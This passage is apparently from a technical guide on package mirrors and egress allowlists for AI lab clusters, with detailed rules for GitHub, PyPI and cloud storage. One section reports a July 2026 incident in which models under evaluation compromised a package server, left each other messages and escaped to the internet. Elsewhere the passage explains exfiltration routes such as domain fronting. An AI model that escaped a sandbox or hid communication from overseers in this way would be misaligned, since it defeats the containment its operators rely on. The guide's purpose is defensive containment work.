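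Users complain about unclear procedures as well as slow ones. Welpton (2025), in *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, reports that British researchers found the procedures for bringing things in and taking results out the most unclear and bureaucratic after the process of getting access. The finding covers data and results as well as packages. Gyimes's *SecureLab User Experience Survey*, which describes a similar service, reports that users wanted a clearer picture of what was already available. NHS Digital's *Installing software packages* describes a simple way to provide one, a folder on every user's desktop that lists the names and versions of all the packages in the service's mirrors. Users there request anything else by email, but the service won't mirror code from GitHub.

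The SecureLab's internal mirror for R and Python packages had a long-running fault, which staff fixed only in spring 2024. In the meantime, they kept a separate local collection of R packages and updated it weekly. A laboratory that removes the public index from its allowlist needs a second server or some other fallback ready. Without one, a single fault will stop every job that installs packages, and the quickest fix will be to put the public index back on the list.

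The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) stopped approving packages one at a time. Its environment now fetches any package from CRAN, the main public collection for R, when a researcher requests it, and scans it for malware before passing it on. HIC calls this "far faster" than manual approval but gives no figures. Scans mostly catch known malware, so HIC accepts more risk than the Turing does at Tier 3.

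Whether that extra risk matters depends on what a bad package could do once inside. In RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs* (2023), some operators asked whether an environment with no way out needs a package list at all, since a malicious user could write the same code by hand. This argument works well for a malicious insider but less well for a tampered package in an honest researcher's job, because that researcher would never have written the code. Even then, the package needs a route out before it can steal anything.

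For most research jobs, closing the outside routes and offering every package is a better use of staff time than reviewing packages one by one. Jobs that hold unreleased weights may justify both closing the routes and screening packages, as the SL5 draft requires.

### The package service in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

All of this depends on the mirror being secure. Nearly every job can connect to it, and it may also accept uploads, because companies use the same software to store their own packages.

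OpenAI's sandboxes for training and testing models got their packages from internal mirrors, including a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. OpenAI chose mirrors because they were more reliable and let sandboxes install packages without contacting public registries. On 8 July 2026, models under evaluation got past the package service and reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had named Artifactory as the service involved.

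Several features of the design made this worse. OpenAI had deliberately given many jobs the same credential for the service. The credential let jobs write files as well as download packages, so models in supposedly separate jobs could leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. A great many jobs could reach the service, and what one model left there could help models in later runs. The service also had its own outside access.

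OpenAI had already tightened the service by then. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that models had compromised the server, and it took the server offline. That day and the next, it removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and limited the types of request that models could send. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the escape happened the next day. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory, and it later removed the service from that environment completely. Its plan from August is to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that such jobs can still reach.

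The early changes were sensible, but untrusted jobs could still connect to a server that could connect to the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards that arrangement as the real fault and calls it "just bad design". JFrog, the vendor, instead argues in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. It adds that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

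The server's design deserves attention before the speed of repairs, because a repair only fixes a flaw that somebody has found. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and two days later the models used another that neither company knew about. A server with no route to the internet would have contained that one too. Fast repairs still matter, especially for customers who run the server themselves and have to install each update.

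### A checklist for the mirror

1. **Give jobs read-only access.** The mirror should accept only the requests that a download needs, and the laboratory's own packages should be published from a different server. Refusing uploads may not be enough. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, its models found another way to leave messages on the service. Administrators should check whether anything one job does on the mirror becomes visible to another job, and OpenAI now uses its own models for some testing of this kind.

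2. **Give each job its own credential, or none.** A credential that expires with the job shows in the log who asked for what, and administrators can cancel it without stopping everybody else's work. Public packages may not need one. Microsoft's instructions for container images turn on anonymous access, which leaves no password to steal but makes requests harder to trace. Tokens for outside services, such as Hugging Face, should stay on the server that does the fetching.

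3. **Split fetching from serving.** The Data Safe Haven's stricter design uses two servers for each source. The outer one downloads from the internet and pushes updates to the inner one, and it accepts no incoming connections at all. The inner one serves the jobs and can't open a connection to anything, including the outer server. An attacker who took over the inner server would still have no direct route to the internet.

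4. **Keep the mirror's own allowlist short.** It should contain only the exact hosts that the mirror downloads from, and it should leave out internal systems that the mirror has no reason to contact.

The split causes the most inconvenience, because it rules out fetching packages on demand. The outer server can partly make up for this by fetching whatever is listed in dependency files that staff have approved, so that most packages are available before a job needs them. The split controls which side opens connections, but some data still flows back to the outer server during each update. A laboratory that fears very capable attackers can replace the link with a data diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. Bandersnatch's *Mirror configuration*, the manual for a tool that copies the Python Package Index, describes how to list newly downloaded files so that an administrator can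 send just those through a diode.

The allowlist takes almost no effort to set up, and it would limit the damage even on a server that does both jobs. The Data Safe Haven's simpler design is an on-demand cache that can contact only the download hosts for Python and R packages. Someone who took it over from a Tier 3 environment could install unapproved packages, but those hosts don't accept uploads. Microsoft's published list is looser, permitting every name under pypi.org and docker.io, including the hosts that accept uploads to PyPI and Docker's public registry. Naming the exact hosts would block uploads to PyPI but not to Docker's registry, which uses the same host for uploads and downloads.

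## Permitting code hosts and cloud storage that also accept uploads

Even with mirrors, the fine-tuning job still needs five outside hostnames, four at GitHub and one for the experiment tracker, and many jobs also use cloud storage. All of these destinations accept uploads. Administrators can usually narrow the allowlist entry for such a destination, and the method depends on whether the service separates uploads from downloads by hostname, by path, or only by the account making the request.

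### What a hostname doesn't show

Suppose two jobs connect to github.com on port 443. One clones a public repository, and the other pushes files to a repository that an attacker created. Both jobs look up the same name, connect to the same addresses and send the same server name. They differ in the path they request, the credential they present and the direction in which most of the data travels. Of these differences, a proxy without TLS interception can see only the last, from the amount of data sent each way.

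The push also attracts little notice. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. Its entry on code repositories, *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), points out that a popular service gives a thief cover if machines on the network already use it. The entry on cloud storage lists many real cases, including groups that copied stolen files to Dropbox and OneDrive. Both entries recommend a web proxy that blocks unauthorised services, but this doesn't help once a laboratory has authorised GitHub.

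MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Code Repository* (2025) suggests looking for programs such as git or curl that send POST requests to a code host right after reading large files. On a training cluster this would raise many false alarms, because jobs routinely read large files and an ordinary git clone also sends POST requests. The check is more useful for jobs that have no reason to contact a code host after setup.

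Makers of AI coding agents, which run commands in sandboxes with the same kind of allowlist, give similar warnings. Anthropic tells users of its agent Claude Code that permitting broad domains such as github.com can create paths for stealing data. The sandbox's proxy filters connections by the hostname the client supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It therefore can't detect domain fronting, in which a client names a permitted site when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request. Anthropic advises users who need a stronger guarantee to run their own proxy with TLS interception.

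OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the network settings of its Codex agent, recommends permitting only the domains and methods that a task needs. But Codex also offers a "Common dependencies" preset of about 70 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com, google.com, azure.com and several container registries. Codex keeps the agent offline by default, so the preset affects only users who turn access on. The security vendor PromptArmor says in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that researchers have demonstrated data theft through the preset and that the attacks still work. A laboratory should check each host in such a preset before copying it.

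### Eight services compared

| Service | Do uploads use the same host as downloads? | Can any customer own space there? | Narrower rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Yes for git, at github.com | Yes, as a path | Path rule for fetching; tenant restriction |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, as a path | Mirror; otherwise path rules and a read-only token |
| Container registries | Yes | Yes, usually as a path | GET and HEAD only, under the paths needed |
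| PyPI | No | Yes, as a project name | Exact hostnames |
| Amazon S3 | Yes | Yes, as a hostname or a path | Exact bucket name; endpoint policy |
| Google Cloud Storage | Yes | Yes, as a hostname or a path | Exact bucket name or path; VPC Service Controls |
| Azure Blob Storage | Yes | Yes, as a hostname | Exact account name |
| Hosted experiment tracker | Yes, since its purpose is to receive data | Yes, as an account | Dedicated installation, or a credential that the proxy inserts |

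If a customer's space has its own hostname, an entry for that exact hostname can permit that space alone. If the space is only a path on a shared hostname, the proxy has to decrypt the request to identify the customer. A tracker's paths may not include the account, in which case only the credential identifies it.

A proxy that decrypts traffic to a container registry can fairly easily allow pulls and block pushes by filtering on the HTTP method. Pulling an image uses GET and HEAD, while pushing one uses POST, PATCH and PUT. Similar rules work for most downloads from npm, the JavaScript package service, which accepts new packages at the same host that serves existing ones.

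### PyPI: a separate host for uploads

Blocking uploads to PyPI doesn't require decrypting traffic. Publishing tools such as twine send each file in a POST request to upload.pypi.org/legacy/, according to PyPI's *Upload API*. Pip doesn't use that host, so exact entries for pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org permit installation and block publishing.

A wildcard entry can permit an upload host that downloads don't need. A sample policy in Docker's documentation, meant to restrict a sandbox to package managers, permits `*.pypi.org` and files.pythonhosted.org. Under Docker's matching rules, `*.pypi.org` covers upload.pypi.org, which accepts uploads, but not pypi.org itself, the index that pip needs. Somebody whose installation fails will probably add pypi.org and keep the wildcard.

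The Codex preset may have the same weakness. It lists pythonhosted.org rather than files.pythonhosted.org, which would help pip only if each entry also covers its subdomains. If so, the pypi.org entry would also cover the upload host. Codex has an optional setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which would block package uploads because they use POST.

Cilium's rules can't distinguish pypi.org from upload.pypi.org if the two share an IP address. A DNS allowlist still stops ordinary upload tools from finding upload.pypi.org, but an egress proxy that checks the server name is more reliable.

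The upload address may also change. A proposal from the Python project for a new upload interface describes upload.pypi.org as the "current" address. If PyPI adopts the new interface, administrators should check the address again, because a move to pypi.org would make a previously safe allowlist entry accept uploads without any edit to the list.

### Git: POST in both directions

GitHub handles fetches and pushes at the same host, so a hostname rule can't separate them. POST requests are usually uploads, but git also uses them to clone, so permitting only GET requests breaks cloning.

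Git's documentation describes two requests for fetching and two for pushing. In both cases, the first gets a list of the repository's branches and tags from the server, and the second transfers the data.

| Action | First request | Second request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone or fetch | GET `/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack` | POST `/git-upload-pack` |
| Push | GET `/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack` | POST `/git-receive-pack` |

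`git-upload-pack` and `git-receive-pack` are named for what the server does. The first sends files to the job, and the second receives files from it. An administrator who blocked `git-upload-pack` to stop uploads would break every clone and leave pushes open.

A GET-only rule permits the first request in both directions and refuses the second. The clone gets as far as the list of branches and then fails. The quick repair is to permit POST for the whole of github.com, and that permits pushes too. The rule should instead match the service's path. For a repository at github.com/example/parser, the proxy needs two permissions, followed by a denial of everything else on the host:

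- GET `/example/parser.git/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack`
- POST `/example/parser.git/git-upload-pack`

Git adds these endings to whatever address the user typed. A researcher who leaves out `.git` sends requests to `/example/parser/`, so the administrator should permit both forms or choose one. Git's documentation allows only one parameter in the first request, so the proxy can require an exact match for everything after the question mark. A proxy that ignores parameters can still stop a push by refusing the second request, which would carry the files.

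According to Git's documentation, servers should also return a 403 error for a service they don't offer. If a proxy returns 403 to the first request of a push, Git therefore receives an error it already handles, and the researcher sees the failure at once.

The two permissions block pushes to every repository, and the final denial blocks the website's other ways of accepting text, such as comments and issues. A fetch still sends some data, because each line in its second request is about 50 bytes and identifies a version that the job wants or already has. GitHub receives these lines, but the repository's owner doesn't see them, so a thief gains little by controlling the repository.

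Repositories that keep large files in Git LFS, an extension for storing them separately, need more work. The LFS client requests both downloads and uploads by sending a POST request to the same path, and only the request body specifies which operation it is. Either the proxy has to inspect the body, or a trusted job has to fetch these files.

All of this requires TLS interception. If an administrator exempts github.com from decryption to fix a certificate error, the path rules stop working there, and Docker specifically warns about exempting hosts that broad. According to its README, *network proxy*, OpenAI's Codex proxy sensibly refuses encrypted connections it can't decrypt when it is in the mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. A missing certificate then breaks the job instead of letting its traffic through unchecked.

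### When GET sends data

Permitting only GET requests works for container images and many file downloads, but it doesn't guarantee that a job can only read. A job can still send text out by putting it in the address it requests.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of Google Forms, which shares the host docs.google.com with ordinary documents. A form's creator can make links that pre-fill its answers, and PromptArmor describes how such a link can send data to an attacker's form through a GET request. An administrator who permits docs.google.com so that jobs can read a shared document therefore can't rely on restricting HTTP methods to stop data from leaving.

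As with DNS lookups, mainly short secrets are at risk. Copying the document into the cluster is simpler than maintaining path rules for Google's forms and documents, and it lets the laboratory leave docs.google.com off the list.

### GitHub's tenant restriction

In addition to path rules, which limit what a job may do on GitHub, a laboratory can use a tenant restriction to limit which accounts the job may use. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) announced such a restriction in September of that year. The laboratory's proxy adds a header, a line of information sent with a web request, to every request for github.com and api.github.com. The header is `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise`, followed by the ID of the laboratory's enterprise account.

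Suppose a tampered package tries to push files to GitHub with the attacker's access token. The proxy adds the header, and GitHub rejects the push with a 403 error because the token belongs to an account outside the laboratory's enterprise. A job can still clone public code without logging in, because the restriction doesn't block anonymous reads of public repositories. This suits a research cluster, where most jobs need other people's code and few need to publish anything.

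GitHub's documentation requires the laboratory to use Enterprise Managed Users, which are accounts it creates and controls, and an enterprise owner must switch the restriction on. The proxy must also intercept TLS, because it can't add the header to an encrypted request. It should overwrite any copy of the header that the job sends, because GitHub rejects requests that contain two.

GitHub extended the header to cover companies with more than one enterprise account (*Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises*, 2025), and its documentation now permits up to 20 IDs. The documentation's troubleshooting section still describes a second ID as an error, so a company with several accounts should test the setting before relying on it.

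Several routes remain outside the restriction:

- Git can also connect over SSH, either on port 22 of github.com or through ssh.github.com. The proxy can't add a header to SSH traffic, so the laboratory has to block both.
- Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments, uses github.dev, which the laboratory has to block separately.
- Apps that connect to GitHub under their own identity can still read from outside organisations, though GitHub blocks their writes.
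- Anyone with a permitted account can upload to the laboratory's own enterprise, and a thief who has access there can collect the files later.

Denying traffic by default and permitting only exact hostnames already blocks the SSH and Codespaces routes. An entry for `*.github.com` would permit both ssh.github.com and uploads.github.com, the host that receives files attached to software releases.

Staff sometimes need a personal account to contribute to public software. GitHub suggests a separate "open source" network on which the proxy doesn't add the header. That works for office laptops, but the exempt network shouldn't include the cluster. GitHub records each blocked request in the enterprise's audit log without naming the account, so administrators need the proxy's own log to find which job sent it.

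A laboratory can also avoid the header by buying the version of GitHub that gives each customer a dedicated subdomain of ghe.com. An ordinary hostname rule can then permit only the laboratory's own repositories, without decrypting traffic. Jobs that need public code would have to get it from a mirror or from copies in those repositories, which is reasonable for the most sensitive classes of job.

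### Limiting and replacing credentials

Jobs often need a credential to read private repositories, models with restricted access or storage buckets. If the credential also allows writing, a mistake in a script can publish files as easily as an attacker can. A read-only credential prevents this with little effort and without decrypting traffic. It should cover only the repositories or buckets that the job uses.

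The laboratory's read-only token does not stop an attacker from pushing data with a different token. PromptArmor points out that any service that accepts uploads from logged-in users can be used to send data out if the attacker can supply the key.

An intercepting proxy can close that gap by replacing credentials. The rules in OpenAI's *network proxy* can match a request's method, path and headers and then change its headers, so an administrator can have the proxy replace the job's credential with an approved one. Data the job sends to a hosted tracker would then go to the laboratory's account, whatever key the job presented. This works only if the service reads its credential from a header.

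Anthropic uses a similar design for the cloud version of Claude Code. Each session's virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential, and an Anthropic proxy outside the machine adds the real GitHub credential. The proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything except a branch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* adds that the proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch before attaching the real credential. GitHub then enforces the repository's branch rules unless the connected account has permission to bypass them, so a laboratory that copies this design should use an account without that permission.

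Anthropic offers a related option for the local version of the agent. Commands in the sandbox see a placeholder instead of a secret, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. This requires TLS interception. The administrator can specify which hosts may receive each secret and should always do so, because otherwise the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every host on the allowlist. If one of those hosts accepts uploads, the proxy could send the secret to the wrong place.

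### Exact names for cloud storage

People often permit `*.amazonaws.com` or `*.blob.core.windows.net` because a job needs one bucket or storage account. PromptArmor warns that any Amazon or Microsoft customer, including an attacker, can register storage under the same parent domain. The wildcard then also matches the attacker's storage.

An exact entry such as `lab-datasets.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` permits one bucket, and `labdatasets.blob.core.windows.net` permits one Azure storage account. Enforcing these entries requires a control that checks hostnames and not just IP addresses, such as an egress proxy, but it doesn't require decrypting traffic.

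A program can name an S3 or Google Cloud Storage bucket either in the hostname or in the path of a request to a shared host. If a job uses the shared host, the administrator should change its settings to use the bucket's own hostname. Adding the shared host to the list would permit everyone's buckets, unless the proxy decrypts the requests and checks the path.

A job can still upload to a bucket permitted by its exact name if the bucket's owner allows it, because the same host accepts reads and writes. This matters little for the laboratory's own private bucket. For someone else's bucket, such as a dataset publisher's, the administrator should add a GET-only rule or use a mirror. The administrator should also remove the entry when the laboratory deletes its bucket, because another customer may then be able to claim the name.

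### Endpoint policies in AWS

Amazon can check who owns a bucket, which a proxy can't do from the name alone. A VPC endpoint is a private connection between a customer's cloud network and an Amazon service, and the customer can attach a policy to it. AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* publishes a policy for S3 that permits a request only if two conditions hold. With a made-up ID, they look like this:

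```json
"StringEquals": {
  "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-lab0example",
  "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-lab0example"
}
```

`ResourceOrgID` identifies the organisation that owns the bucket, and `PrincipalOrgID` identifies the organisation whose credential signed the request. A job that uses its normal credential to copy files to a thief's bucket fails the `ResourceOrgID` condition, and one that also uses the thief's credential fails both. Jobs can still use the laboratory's own buckets, subject to their usual permissions.

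AWS's service control policy can look similar. An article on the AWS security blog explains that this policy stops an organisation's own identities from using untrusted storage, but doesn't apply to a thief's credential, which belongs to a different organisation. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* therefore relies on the endpoint policy to limit what a network can reach, since it applies to every request through the endpoint, whoever signed it.

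The endpoint policy needs no TLS interception, because Amazon has to decrypt the request anyway, but it applies only to S3 traffic that passes through the endpoint. According to AWS's *Controlling access from VPC endpoints with bucket policies*, an endpoint changes only the route that requests take, and S3's public addresses continue to work. If the egress proxy also permits S3 hostnames, a job can bypass the policy by reaching S3 through the proxy. Administrators should remove those hostnames from the proxy's list and rely on default deny to block direct connections.

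The policy also blocks useful requests. A job can't read a public dataset from another organisation's bucket, because that bucket fails the ownership condition. Amazon's own buckets, which some of its services use to deliver files, also fail it. The administrator can add a statement that permits reads from particular outside buckets, but it should not permit writes.

The ownership check does not stop a thief from uploading data to a bucket inside the laboratory's organisation that outsiders can read, so the laboratory also has to control which of its buckets are public or shared. AWS also describes a bucket policy that accepts requests only from chosen networks or endpoints. This protects the bucket's contents if somebody steals a credential and tries to use it from elsewhere.

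### VPC Service Controls in Google Cloud

Google's VPC Service Controls does a similar job at the level of projects, which Google Cloud customers use to group their resources. An administrator draws a perimeter around the laboratory's projects and networks, and Google's services refuse requests that cross it unless a rule permits them. A job inside the perimeter therefore can't copy files to an attacker's bucket in an outside project, even with a valid credential for that bucket.

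Google decides whether to allow the request after decrypting it and identifying the project that owns the bucket, so the control works even where storage shares an address with a permitted service. The laboratory's proxy doesn't have to intercept any traffic.

The cluster's requests need to reach Google from a network inside the perimeter. Google provides a domain name, restricted.googleapis.com, for services that support these controls, and administrators can direct the cluster's traffic there while blocking the public route. If a proxy outside the perimeter also permits Google's storage hosts, jobs have a second route, and the perimeter's outbound rules may not apply to it.

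The perimeter doesn't cover every Google service, and it doesn't affect storage at Amazon or Microsoft. Uploads to projects inside the perimeter are still possible. The exceptions that administrators add for outside partners need as much care as allowlist entries. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group connected to MITRE, lists VPC Service Controls among Google's defences against theft over web services. That listing reflects a judgement about the control's purpose and doesn't replace a test on the laboratory's own network.

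### Four questions to ask about a domain

In May 2026, PromptArmor published four questions for deciding whether a domain belongs on an allowlist. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells monitoring of risks from AI products, but anyone can check the questions against a service's documentation. PromptArmor wrote them for coding agents that fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. They apply equally well to a tampered package or a dishonest employee. The last column of the table adds a remedy based on each question.

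| Question | Example of a "yes" | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do users get their own addresses, where they can monitor requests? | Virtual machines under cloudapp.azure.com | Permit the exact hostname |
| Would an API accept content sent with an attacker's key? | A hosted experiment tracker | Tenant restriction, or a credential that the proxy inserts |
| Can a job submit content to a place that an attacker controls? | Google Forms at docs.google.com | Path rule, or leave the host out |
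| Does an untrusted party control the domain? | An unknown person's website | Have staff check the file and copy it in |

The answers depend on the exact hostname. Asking the questions about the company that runs a service is not very informative, because the answer to at least one is nearly always yes. If the list permits only the exact hostname pypi.org, the answers to the second and third questions are no, because the upload interface is on a different hostname. For github.com, both answers are yes.

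All four questions concern data leaving the cluster. PromptArmor also warns about hosts that serve other users' content, because an attacker can put malware or new instructions there for a compromised agent to fetch. According to GitHub, the hosts under githubusercontent.com provide data but don't accept it. They therefore pose a much smaller upload risk than github.com, but a job that can reach them can still download whatever a stranger has published there.

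### Narrowing the five remaining hosts

For the fine-tuning job, these entries would replace five unrestricted ones.

| Host | Narrowed entry | TLS interception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| github.com | The two fetch requests for the job's repository | Required |
| codeload.github.com | None if the job uses git; otherwise GET under the repository's path | Required if permitted |
| objects.githubusercontent.com | Exact name, only if the job needs a release file | Not required to block uploads |
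| release-assets.githubusercontent.com | Exact name, only if the job needs a release file | Not required to block uploads |
| api.wandb.ai | None if the laboratory runs its own tracker; otherwise the proxy inserts the laboratory's key | Required if permitted |

A job that clones one repository and reports to an internal tracker needs only the first entry. The job can clone the repository during setup, so the proxy can remove that entry before training begins. If a job must use the public tracker, the inserted key determines which account receives the data, but the job can still send anything it can read. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* is therefore right to recommend narrowly scoped rules and keeping network access off unless a task needs it.

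## How the list of permitted destinations grows

With mirrors and narrower rules, the fine-tuning job can run with access to only one outside hostname. But a cluster runs many other jobs, and administrators are regularly asked to add destinations and almost never asked to remove them. Most additions are reasonable at the time. The list gets longer because entries stay after the jobs that needed them end, and it gets riskier because some entries permit far more than the job needed.

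### Where new entries come from

Suppose a long training run reaches its final test on a Friday evening and fails because it can't download a benchmark from a university's website. The results are due on Monday, and the person who reviews requests has gone home. If the run holds 512 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 60 hours costs about $61,000. The administrator on call reasonably permits the website, but the download redirects to a second hostname and fails again. To avoid a third failure, the administrator permits the university's whole domain for every job on the cluster.

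*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* found that administrators often grant too much access when they resolve a denial, and that 38.1% of the cases ended in a security misconfiguration. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error by people who had misunderstood why the system refused access. The study covers access controls in general, so the percentage may be different for lists of permitted network destinations.

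The list can grow even if nobody starts a new kind of job, because services move their files. Hugging Face, for example, keeps changing the hosts that deliver its downloads. One user traced five hostnames, and Hugging Face's own table lists nine, including three of those five. A laboratory that permitted the user's five and later added the table's nine would have eleven entries. Somebody reports a missing host because a download stops, but a retired host causes no failures, so its entry stays on the list.

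Some software also downloads from storage that many companies share. Depot rents out machines for building software, and Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* gives sample rules for building a Docker image with the Go language. After a rule that denies everything, the sample permits five hosts:

- docker.io
- auth.docker.io
- proxy.golang.org
- sum.golang.org
- storage.googleapis.com

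The first four destinations belong to Docker's registry and Go's package service, which the build obviously needs. The fifth, storage.googleapis.com, is Google's shared storage host, and Depot explains only that it gives access to Google Cloud Storage. Presumably some step in the build downloads a file from there. If the build fails without it, a researcher can truthfully tell a reviewer that the build needs it. But unless the laboratory uses a narrower rule, the entry also permits uploads to buckets that the laboratory doesn't control.

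Besides the five entries, Depot automatically adds its own domains and the addresses of GitHub Actions (GitHub's service for running automated builds) and AWS services to the list. A reviewer who reads only the rules the customer wrote would miss these.

Copying a ready-made list can add dozens of entries in one decision. Palo Alto Networks publishes a 95-entry feed of hostnames for GitHub Actions. Twenty of the entries are individual Azure storage accounts, from productionresultssa0.blob.core.windows.net to productionresultssa19.blob.core.windows.net. The feed also contains `*.core.windows.net`, which covers all twenty and any other Azure customer's storage account. It has similar wildcards for github.com and githubusercontent.com. On a firewall whose wildcards match names at every depth, seven of the 95 entries would permit everything that the full feed does. Importing the whole feed approves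 these wildcards even if someone has reviewed each of the twenty storage accounts individually.

People use a wildcard for numbered hosts like these because a list of individual hosts can be incomplete or go out of date. If an administrator permitted only the first ten accounts, a job would fail whenever GitHub sent it to the eleventh. If the administrator then permitted all twenty, jobs would start failing again if GitHub added another, perhaps months later. One wildcard prevents these failures and the requests that would follow, but it also permits any other host under that domain without anyone asking the administrator, even if an attacker owns that host.

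Old entries often began as temporary exceptions. An outside company might test a model for two weeks and ask the laboratory to send the results to the company's storage bucket. The two-week limit is in the request, but the proxy rule has no end date. The test ends, the researcher who arranged it moves to another team, and the rule stays. A year later, an administrator sees an unfamiliar bucket name and can't tell whether anyone still needs it.

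Old entries can also become more dangerous, because domain names change hands. Many websites send the visitor's browser a list of hosts from which it may load scripts. *Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used the Internet Archive to track these lists on 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, 50 had at least one that had expired, appeared to be mistyped or pointed to a private network address. The restaurant site Zomato listed an expired domain for 39 days, and the credit company Experian listed a mistyped one for seven months. Anyone who registered such a domain would have gained its permission to supply scripts.

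### Who bears the cost

Refusing to add a host to the list hinders the researcher immediately, while approving it creates a small risk for everyone whose files are accessible to the jobs that can connect to it. A thief probably won't use the new host in any given month. If one eventually does, investigators may not be able to tell which entry the thief used, and the person who approved it may have left the company.

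The reviewer has much the same incentives. Refusing a request annoys a colleague immediately, while carelessly approving one usually earns thanks. Diekmann, Hupel and Carle (2016), in *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets*, rely on this asymmetry when they suggest how to replace an old firewall. They expect no complaints if the new firewall permits at least everything the old one did, assuming that "users only complain if services no longer work". A laboratory that judged its allowlist by the number of complaints would therefore rate the most permissive list best.

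Removing an entry is even less attractive to an administrator than refusing one. Nobody notices a correct removal, but if a job still needs the host, it fails and everybody knows whose change caused it. The log helps, but a host that a job uses only twice a year can easily be missing from it. Administrators rarely have evidence as strong as Diekmann and colleagues had about a rule on their own laboratory's firewall. The rule could never apply to any traffic, but they still changed it to record matches and saw none for months before concluding that they could remove it.

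Researchers have good reasons to want a longer list. They often can't know in advance which hosts a library will contact, and a blocked connection can look exactly like a broken website. They also still need a file after the request for it is refused, so someone may download it on a laptop and copy it to the cluster. Arenas and colleagues warned about this kind of workaround. The laboratory then loses the proxy's record of where the file came from.

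Researchers can point out that permitting one more host often adds little risk. If a job can already push to any repository on github.com, permitting a second code host barely helps someone trying to steal data. Refusing the second host without restricting the first inconveniences the researcher for almost no benefit. It is better to narrow the entry for github.com and then judge the second host on its merits.

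Refusals also do some harm that the people refusing don't see. Researchers who expect a long argument over a dataset may choose a different experiment and never send a request. No figure exists for the experiments dropped this way, but the review log shows fewer requests, and a manager could take that as evidence that the restrictions are working well.

### Evidence from firewalls

No AI laboratory appears to have published a history of its allowlist, so the evidence here is by analogy, from company firewalls, university networks and websites. Most of the firewall studies cover rules for incoming as well as outgoing traffic, and few of the networks resemble a cluster where researchers install new software every week.

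The closest record to a laboratory's own history comes from a networking research group at the Technical University of Munich. Its main firewall had 2,800 rules in a 2013 snapshot and about 4,000 in a 2014 one. Diekmann and colleagues call it obvious that these rule sets "have historically grown", but they don't say how much of the growth came from new machines and how much from old rules that nobody removed. *Directed Security Policies* (2014), which counts approximately 2,983 rules on the same firewall in November 2013, explains that the rules mainly control which hosts may start a connection. They generally protect the group's machines from the outside world, with many exceptions. The firewall is a useful example of how exceptions accumulate, but it isn't an egress allowlist.

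*The Evolution of Network Configuration* (Kim, Benson and colleagues, 2011) examines five years of saved configurations from the routers, switches and firewalls at Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin. The number of access-control lines on Georgia Tech's firewalls grew about sixfold. Part of that growth came from new firewalls, so it doesn't mean that each firewall's list became six times as long. Kim and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other networks.

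They also recorded a large clean-up around January 2008, when Georgia Tech removed hundreds of access-control lines from several core routers. It had just taken several subnets (sections of the network) out of service, which made the lines obsolete. This suggests that staff can remove a rule much more easily when they know that whatever it served is gone. An allowlist entry that names a job or project, rather than only a hostname, similarly helps staff tell when the entry is no longer needed.

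FireMon's *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (June 2026) reported that 69% of firewall rules were unused, 45% had no owner or documentation, and 17% were redundant or overridden by other rules. FireMon sells software for managing firewall rules and published the figures to launch a new version of its product. The figures come from 9.2 million checks on its customers' systems. Infosecurity Magazine dates the checks from January 2025 onwards.

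FireMon could check one firewall thousands of times, so the number of checks doesn't show how many firewalls were in the sample. Its announcement gives neither the number of firewalls nor the number of companies. Companies that buy this kind of software may also have messier rules than those that don't.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that a rule counts as unused if no traffic matches it during the measurement period, but doesn't say how long that period is. If it were 30 days, a host that jobs contacted about once a quarter, at irregular times, would have a 72% chance of looking unused. A laboratory therefore can't use the 69% figure to estimate what share of its own entries it could safely delete. The 45% without an owner or documentation may be the more useful warning, because administrators need that information to decide whether to delete an entry.

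Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, conducted two studies of whether larger rule sets contain more mistakes. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) looked for 12 kinds of error, such as allowing any service in from outside, in 37 rule sets collected in 2000 and 2001 from firewalls made by one company. It measured complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of network objects they refer to, and the number of pairs of network connections on the firewall. The number of errors was roughly the natural logarithm of that total, plus 1.5. A firewall with a complexity of 100 would have about six of the 12 errors, and one with a complexity of 1,000 would have more than eight.

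Every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity score below 100, but two other firewalls with scores below 100 had at least six errors.

*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from two manufacturers' firewalls, collected between 2003 and 2005, and checked for 36 kinds of error. It used a new measure of complexity that gave more weight to the number of network connections. A firewall that scored 1,000 on this measure would have about 14 errors, and one that scored 10,000 would have about 22. Rule sets from newer versions of the firewall software did not have fewer errors.

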